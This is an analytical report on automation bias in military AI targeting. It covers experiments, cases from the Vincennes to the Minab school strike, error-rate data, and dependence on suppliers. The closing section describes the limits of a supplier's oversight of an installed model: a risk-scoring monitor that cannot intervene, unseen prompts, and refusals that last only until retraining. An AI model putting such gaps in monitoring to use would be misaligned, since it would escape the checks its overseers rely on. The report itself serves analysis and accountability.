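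A system's good record is a sound reason to rely on it, but it also leads people to rely on it too much. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users who almost never see a mistake stop looking for one, and they may overreact when they do see one. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a failure increased distrust even of systems that are normally very reliable. A unit could therefore trust a detector too much for months, then ignore it for weeks after one bad strike.

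People are more likely to over-trust or ignore a system's advice when they cannot see how the system produced it. An analyst who cannot see why a detector drew a box around a truck can judge the detection only by the detector's reputation. Explanations do not necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

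Horowitz and Kahn tested how experience of AI affects reliance on its advice among 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China included only city dwellers. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a person or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

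The upper end of that curve is less certain than the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly, and the "AI background" index gave knowledge half as much weight as either experience or familiarity. Many people at the top of the scale had probably used AI and heard a lot about it without understanding it. The study is therefore better evidence that slight exposure to AI leads to overconfidence than that expertise corrects it.

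People's confidence in their own ability also affects how they treat machine advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Leah Chong and colleagues in which people with low self-confidence were more willing to rely on AI, while high self-confidence could lead people to reject its advice unfairly. A new analyst may therefore trust an alert too much, while a veteran may trust the same alert too little.

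Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, put similar questions to nearly 100 senior officers and nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he writes that the cadets trusted AI-enabled weapons and equipment more and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly those expected to contribute most to the mission. The two groups differ in rank, age, combat experience and familiarity with computers, so the surveys cannot show which of these explains the gap.

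### Do soldiers behave differently?

Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 took part for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

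All participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

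In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to be misled. In the researchers' statistical model, cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following the AI when it was wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for members of the public (15.0 to 21.3). The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which are lower because they include rounds in which the AI was right.

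Some of this gap may reflect skill at recognising aircraft rather than wariness of machines. In the practice rounds the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The same analysis shows no effect of AI background, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that West Point's teaching about AI made the difference.

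The paper reports that algorithm aversion was about equally common in both groups, at 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. These figures probably overstate it. The researchers counted it as aversion when people did not change their answer after correct advice, and judging by the number of rounds in their calculation, they seem to have included people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The figures therefore do not show that soldiers reject almost half of the good advice they get.

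The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, since nobody could correct an answer when no advice came. The cadets also faced no danger, fatigue or pressure from an impatient commander. The experiment shows that a military group can resist bad advice on a short, checkable task. That is encouraging, but such a task is very different from a month of night shifts with a detector that is nearly always right.

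In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who will decide how to use such systems. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI-enabled technologies that the US Army might use in a large war. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

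Almost all of these averages lie above 0.5, the neutral point, although Lushenko concludes that officers are sceptical. Only the average for the deadliest technologies fell below it, at 0.47. His sample was also small and unrepresentative, and the survey told officers how many civilians each technology would kill, which no commander knows in advance. The survey is good evidence of what senior officers want from AI, but Skitka's results with students give reason to doubt that it predicts what the same officers would do when tired and facing a queue of targets.

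### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

Adding a second reviewer may not make up for a careless first one. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, a pilot pressed the buttons and a co-pilot helped to watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the students who worked alone.

One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Working with a machine can have the same effect. In her first experiment, students who felt that the monitor let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

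In the example of the 10,000 objects, two careful reviewers who each remove 80 per cent of the false alerts they see would cut them from 490 to about 20, and about 90 per cent of the remaining alerts would be right. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and removes only 20 per cent, 314 false alerts remain and about 36 per cent of alerts are right. With one careful reviewer working alone, 65 per cent would be right.

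In a headquarters, the chain of assumptions can be longer. The analyst assumes that engineers have tested the detector in this terrain, and the reviewer assumes that the analyst watched the video. The commander sees two names on the file and assumes that both people examined the truck. These assumptions are not unreasonable, but each signature makes the file look more reliable even though nobody has checked it. Recording what each person did ("watched the video", "read the summary only") would at least show the commander what had not been checked.

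Superiors also influence how much their staff question a machine. Lushenko points out that people sometimes trust AI because they have watched others use it, and that leaders set norms for their subordinates. An analyst who sees her colonel accept every recommendation learns that objections are unwelcome. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not with the operator's psychology. Training operators to be more sceptical would then achieve little, because they would still have to follow the procedures.

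Approval from above can also make it less clear who is responsible. Officers in Lushenko's survey who favoured congressional approval of military AI tended to trust the technology more, although the statistical evidence is weak. He suggests that such approval may help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, it makes officers more comfortable with a system without improving it.

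### Loss of skill

Checking a target file takes largely the same skill as producing one. Analysts learn that skill by judging thousands of images and later finding out whether they were right. If software makes the easy judgments, new analysts get less of this practice. They also spend little time on images that triggered no alert, which is where errors of omission occur.

The loss of skill can stay hidden for years because the first people to supervise a new tool learned their trade without it. They remember what a launcher looks like under camouflage netting and can tell when the tool's label is absurd. Successors who learn the work with the tool may lack the experience to spot such errors.

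John Ringquist and David Thompson, instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff School, draw on Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) to argue that commanders develop practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, and that habitually deferring to software erodes it even if the software's answers are good. They call this moral deskilling. A commander who spends a year choosing from ranked lists may get faster at choosing but take longer to notice when every option is wrong. Ringquist and Thompson do not want officers to avoid AI, and they suggest that someone who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

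This argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it cannot establish how fast such skills fade or whether occasional practice would preserve them. Armed forces could answer part of this with little effort by giving a unit's analysts unlabelled footage with known contents every few months and comparing their scores over time. Moral judgement is harder to score, but armed forces could at least record during exercises whether commanders ever propose an option that the software did not.

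### Which remedies work

Skitka's experiment with pairs also compared three kinds of training. Students who were told only that they could verify the monitor's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Those who also learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. A few minutes of teaching about the bias therefore cut commission errors by about a third, but these students still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions. None of the training reduced errors of omission, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. An armed force should therefore expect little benefit from relying on a warning label or an order to double-check.

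**Displayed confidence.** In the West Point experiment, some participants read that their adviser had been extensively tested, and others that it was still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with the one still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate with both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The paper's tables imply higher switching rates overall, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact levels.

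Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It was sensible given what the cadets could have known, but the researchers had randomised the advice, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Trained users will follow a confidence label whether or not it is deserved, so an inflated label is more dangerous with them. A score of 80 per cent on a targeting screen helps only if about eight in ten such alerts are right under present conditions. A score calculated on the exercise range described earlier would show 82 per cent in a town where only 27 per cent of alerts were right.

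Having analysts make their own judgement before they see the machine's label should stop the label from influencing their first impression. The West Point experiment can't show whether this helps, because everyone in it answered before receiving advice, leaving no comparison group. Its participants followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students did, but this is only weak evidence for the method, because Skitka's students were doing several tasks at once and had an aid that was usually right.

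The method works only if the software hides its yellow box until the analyst has answered. It also takes time, so staff with thousands of alerts a day could not use it for all of them, but they could use it for a random sample and for any target near civilians. Committing to an answer first may also lead people to defend it against better advice.

A headquarters could plant known false alerts in the queue and see which reviewers catch them. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer would remove about 16 of 20 planted alerts and a careless one about four, so a supervisor could tell them apart within days. Skitka planted errors to measure automation bias, but she did not test whether planting them reduces it. There is some reason to expect that it would, because regular planted errors would remind reviewers that the system can fail, and the students in her study who thought bad instructions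 were more frequent followed fewer of them. (She states the reverse in her written summary, but her table of correlations is clear.)

A planted target that reached the real queue could get someone killed, so the software would have to remove it automatically before anyone could assign a weapon. Supervisors would also have to plant some genuine targets, because reviewers who know that only false alerts count towards their score will start rejecting everything doubtful.

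### The cost of rejecting good advice

Skitka's unaided students responded correctly to about 84 of the 100 events, and the aided students to about 89, despite the errors that the monitor caused. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the students' errors on routine events were mostly misses, the monitor prevented about nine misses overall and caused about four wrong actions. It was therefore worth having if a wrong action was less than about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. A commander hunting for trucks in a town would probably consider striking a water tanker far more than 2.3 times as bad as missing a truck. If a missile is about to hit a crowded base, however, he may think a miss is worse than a false alarm.

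RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that armed forces still use too many people for tasks that technology can do better and faster. Even elite operators should sometimes leave the controls to the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells not to touch the control stick during catapult launches from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle of climb more safely than they can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft. Kahn argues more broadly that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

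The catapult is a favourable case for automation, though. Each launch follows the same physics, the Navy has done it many times, and everyone knows within seconds whether it worked. But an enemy who hides launchers among water tankers changes his methods once he learns what the detector looks for, and the staff may never find out what was in the truck they destroyed. In the reported tests where human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven, routinely deferring to the software would have made an analyst less accurate. Lushenko also cites research in which teams of people and software did worse than the better of the two working alone.

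Over-trusting machine advice and ignoring it have both killed people. Patriot missile crews relied on faulty automated identifications in 2003, while in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct one and shot down an Iranian airliner. Yet armed forces and diplomats focus more on over-trust, known as automation bias, partly because people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Rejected advice also leaves less of a trace. If a reviewer dismisses a correct alert about a launcher and it fires on a barracks the next day, investigators may study the barracks' defences and never learn that the software had found the launcher. A headquarters that wants to know which error its own staff make more often has to keep and later check the alerts they rejected as well as the ones they approved.

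## What happened in operations that relied on automated systems

A mistaken strike can result from a machine's faulty calculation, from false data that the machine processed correctly, or from people misreading a correct result. Investigators can tell these apart only if they have a record of what the system displayed and what its users did. They had one for the USS Vincennes in 1988 because the ship's computers recorded radar data. For the most recent case, the American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, the public has had to rely mostly on anonymous officials' accounts of an unreleased Pentagon inquiry.

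### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, a cruiser with the US Navy's new Aegis air-defence system, was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and headed for Dubai on a route that passed close to the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

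Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, and his 1988 report compares the tapes with the crew's memories. On the tapes, the aircraft climbs steadily and transmits a civilian transponder code. Several crew members remembered an F-14 fighter descending towards them and gaining speed.

The mistake began when a console operator reported a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes contain no such code from the airliner. Fogarty thought the operator had probably left his equipment set to the range of the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor also looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. Once people in the control room had heard "F-14", they interpreted what they saw to fit it, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". One of them kept reporting that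 the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat, while he was also directing a gun battle.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But those data were not easy to use. The large screens in front of the captain showed no altitudes, so somebody had to read them off a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma describe another weakness in a 2001 article on data quality. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and the old number then passed to an American aircraft that was descending many miles away. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. Nobody has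 proved that this happened, but it would explain the false reports better than stress alone.

The frigate USS Sides, which was nearby, was tracking the same aircraft as the Vincennes, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat. His ship was not in a gunfight, which probably made that judgment easier. Iran has never accepted that the shooting was an accident. In 1992 Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer at the time of the shooting, conceded that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters, which the Pentagon had originally denied.

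### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system made nearly the opposite mistake. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and so as an attack on the battery itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

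The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, traced the misclassification to criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The Tornado's descent matched them, so the software correctly applied rules that were wrong for airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could not see the wider air picture available to other units. Their training had taught them to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

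Two days after that, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without hurting anyone. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the third incident, on 2 April, in *Army of None* (2018). Interference between Patriot radars had probably produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, believing that a person would still have to decide to fire. But the battery's computer was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready it fired two missiles, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

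The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the Iraq war, while the Patriot missile system had engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could get the crew killed. In Iraq, nearly everything in the air was friendly. If the software had mistaken just one in 10,000 friendly sorties for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

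John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army over several decades, puts more of the blame on the Army itself. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he explains that earlier tests had revealed the classification problems, but the Army neither fixed them nor taught crews to expect them. It trained soldiers to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley argues that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to recognise the rare cases when the machine is wrong. Drills do not build that expertise, and he doubted that the Army had changed its training enough since the war.

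An order to trust the display would probably have saved the airliner, and the opposite order might have saved the Tornado. Carlson, aboard the Sides, and other air-defence units in Kuwait had better information than the people in the control rooms, but it did not reach the decision-makers in time.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Aegis and Patriot crews judged aircraft that approached them, whereas Lavender, the Israeli army's ranking software, concerns people the army went looking for. The main account is *'Lavender'* (2024) by Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and been directly involved with AI targeting.

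Officers said that early in the war, staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred results from Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, and found it about 90 per cent accurate at identifying people affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists without examining the reasons for each name. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 Palestinians. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", reported when a man Lavender had marked entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there. According to the officers, during the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

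If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would have had no militant affiliation, or only a loose one. Reviewing all the names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for a team of five. Checking the target's sex made some sense because Hamas's armed wing has no women, but it would catch an error only when Lavender had marked a woman, not when it had mistaken a civilian man for a militant.

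The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers or militants' relatives because their patterns of communication resembled those of militants. The training data may explain some of these errors, since one source said that the people who trained the system had included civil-defence workers among its examples of Hamas operatives. The officers also described errors in how the systems were used. The location program could be hours out of date, and officers recalled strikes that killed a family after the target had left the house. Such a strike would not count against Lavender's 90 per cent figure, because the software may have identified the man correctly.

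The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and says analysts must examine each target independently. But in a 2023 lecture, before the war, the head of an AI centre in Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning to find members of armed groups.

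The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests, because a ranked database works as a target list if officers accept its top entries without further checks. The accounts differ on whether officers did so. The six sources agree on the main points, but their testimony cannot establish how every unit worked. Outsiders cannot examine the sample behind the 90 per cent figure or tell what the checkers compared the names with. If the checkers used the same intelligence files that Lavender was trained on, the true error rate could be much higher.

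### Barisha and the Airwars study of Somalia

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

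Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so an accuracy test would count this as a success. The commander decided that the vehicle was a threat. Even so, the men might well have got home if the software had not drawn attention to them. A detector that finds more objects will also find more harmless ones, and during a raid someone has to decide within moments what each object is. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book, so the case rests on her reporting.

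Shabibi also looks for a pattern in Somalia, where Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so the study cannot directly compare aided and unaided strikes. It relies on timing instead, and finds that civilian harm rose with the introduction of AI. The companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), presents this finding as a challenge to advocates who claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or less harmful.

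But the number of strikes rose sharply in the same years. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 48 under Barack Obama and 219 in Donald Trump's first term, an increase from six a year to about 55. If every strike had carried the same risk to civilians, the yearly harm would have risen about ninefold even if software had played no part. A fair comparison would therefore have to use the harm per strike.

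The rules had also changed in March 2017, when Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from limits Obama had imposed to protect civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations. The investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much civilian harm commanders may accept. Looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

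The nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival are too short to separate the effects of the two. Suppose three of 30 strikes in that period harmed civilians. If Maven then halved the risk, one or two of the next 30 would do so, and chance could easily produce that difference. Analysts in Somalia also soon stopped using the first algorithms, so those algorithms can't have caused or prevented much harm.

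The study therefore cannot show that AI caused the extra deaths. Its more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence of reduced harm, is better supported. That conclusion puts the burden of proof on officials who say Maven has made strikes more precise.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account, Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

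The prosecutor in Minab gave a final death toll of 156 in April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The toll consisted of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Most of the pupils on the prosecutor's list were boys, although many press accounts call the school a girls' school.

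**How the site became a target.** The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* (NDTV) adds that a commercial image from 2018 showed bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 some American analysts recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility seven years later.

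Officers at US Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026). The newspaper later reported that the officers had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, since imagery from 2019 should have shown the same playground. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the school but nobody recognised it.

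Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform warned users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites CNN. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency". The administration had demanded an overwhelming first blow, which Bloomberg's sources say shortened the time for finalising targets. They also say that the depleted civilian-protection teams never reviewed the site.

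The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes. They did not accuse the software of choosing the school by itself, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* finds no public evidence that it did. Palantir says it is not responsible for gaps in the underlying intelligence and that nothing shows its software caused the error, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. After the strike, the company built tools to detect inconsistencies in intelligence that human reviewers had missed, which suggests that software could have helped catch the error, regardless of who caused it.

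Accounts differ on what the language model did. Drawing on earlier reports, The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day while working inside Maven. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. The source has an interest in saying so, but nobody has published a log that would settle the question.

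In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said that humans were at fault. An almost identical failure in 1999, which did not involve AI, gives this view some support. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An analyst had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

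A staff working by hand from the same database could thus have put the school on its list. But it probably would not have finalised 1,000 targets in time for the first day, and a target lower on a shorter list might have waited until someone looked at a new photograph. Maven may therefore have contributed by speeding up the work, without making any error itself. This is the most plausible role for AI at Minab on the evidence so far, but it is an inference, not a published finding. The commanders may also have repeated both mistakes seen in earlier cases, by relying too much on one part of their software and dismissing a correct warning from another.

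The first two stages of the damage assessment took about a week and indicated that the United States was responsible for the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally go through all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. One source said Central Command had blocked others from looking into the strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation by a general from outside the command replaced the third stage. That general submitted findings in April, and the official said Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers.

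Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in May that the case was complex because the school lay on an active cruise-missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). His description is hard to reconcile with the wall and the separate entrances. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Their conclusion does not establish what part AI played in it.

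Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI was partly to blame. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", which does not answer the question, because people can rely too much on software while still making the decisions themselves. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer who spoke to Lyngaas, framed the issue better by asking whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output based on it.

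The pressure grew during the autumn. On 16 September witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The same month Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cites the strike. More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October about civilian deaths in Iran. Officials nevertheless planned to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A provision in the House's draft defence bill would oblige the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but a command could put off that deadline indefinitely by continuing to call its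 investigation unfinished.

### Error rates with and without AI

| Case | Machine | Data | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Measured correctly but made altitude hard to read | Correct from the airliner | Misread a climbing airliner as a diving fighter |
| Patriot and Tornado | Classified an aircraft as a missile | No transponder reply | Trusted the classification |
| Patriot and F/A-18 | Tracked a missile that did not exist | Probable radar interference | Readied launchers that were in automatic mode |
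| Lavender, by the officers' account | Wrong about one name in ten | Loosely labelled training examples | Approved names in about 20 seconds |
| Barisha | Detected a real vehicle | No known error | Judged the vehicle a threat |
| Minab, by officials' accounts | No proven malfunction | School still listed as a military site | Bypassed warnings and relied too heavily on AI |

A more accurate classifier might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the men at Barisha, and it would have helped at Minab only if someone had given it a recent photograph. In most of these cases a person made or approved the decision to attack. Their approval added little protection when they had no time to look for contrary evidence or when that evidence was in a system they couldn't see. However, all six cases are failures, and strikes that a commander called off because the software showed civilians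 nearby rarely make the news, so these cases can show how such systems fail but can't show how often they do.

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of wrong strikes, and the counts differ widely. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي*, citing the Guardian, reports that US Africa Command admits to killing six civilians in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170. The Nation's figures add up to about 519 American strikes there since the presidency of George W. Bush. That is one civilian death for every 87 strikes by the command's count, or one for every three by Airwars' highest estimate.

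Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof, because the command accepts a death only if the evidence shows that it was more likely than not responsible. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes how it applied this standard to a 2025 operation near Jamaame, where residents reported 10 to 12 deaths. The command confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area but did not say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. In earlier cases, it denied harm at first and later acknowledged it. A new targeting system could appear to reduce mistakes only because investigators looked into fewer of them.

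Researchers also need to know which strikes used AI. Lawfare cites two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified people in 2021 and killed ten civilians. The first came before Project Maven existed. Nobody outside the Pentagon can safely assume that the second was also a human error made without AI, because the public learned of Maven's role at Barisha only seven years after the event.

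Laboratory scores do not show how these systems perform in operations. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy at recognising objects fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, about half its overall rate. The figure comes from Pentagon data published in 2024, and later models may do better. More importantly, such scores measure only whether the software can name an object. At Minab, the missiles hit the building the officers had chosen, but the database entry was out of date, and even perfect object recognition would not have revealed that.

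Even a proven fall in the error rate would not show that civilians were safer. A force that strikes 1,000 targets and gets 2 per cent of them wrong makes 20 mistakes, while one that strikes 13,000 and gets 1 per cent wrong makes 130. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If they use the time saved by software to carry out more strikes, more civilians can die even when detection becomes more accurate.

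Each year, the Pentagon could publish how many strikes it carried out with and without AI-nominated targets, how many of each it later reviewed, and how many it found to be wrong. These totals would not reveal any source or location. Comparing the two groups would require care, because commanders may use AI for the harder targets. Publication would also need to start soon, because once every headquarters plans its strikes with Maven, there will be no current strikes without AI to compare.

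## Dependence on suppliers and the loss of fallback systems

A headquarters that plans its strikes with Maven depends on Palantir, the companies that train the language models inside Maven, and the cloud providers that run those models. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with one of these companies, Anthropic, and took more than seven months to remove Anthropic's Claude models, which the Pentagon was using in a war at the time. The lawsuits that followed revealed in unusual detail what a supplier can do to a model after an armed force has installed it.

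### What a supplier can do after installation

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that the supplier sets during training. To use one on a classified network, the Pentagon or a contractor loads a copy onto computers that the supplier's staff cannot reach from outside.

| Route of influence | Does it work on a model already installed on a classified network? |
|---|---|
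| Contract limit on use | Only if the customer obeys it or a court enforces it |
| Refusals learned in training | Yes, until the customer retrains or replaces the model |
| Update that changes behaviour | Only if the customer installs the new version |
| Withdrawal of service | The installed copy keeps working, but new versions and technical help stop |
| Failure of a cloud or network link | Yes, whatever the supplier wants |

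*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of these routes. Its technical details come mostly from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector work, but the government offered no evidence against them.

Anthropic's contract terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but the company could not see what Pentagon users typed and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden request. A monitor in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. Anthropic would have learned of a breach by an officer only if somebody reported it. In the commercial version, the company can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it.

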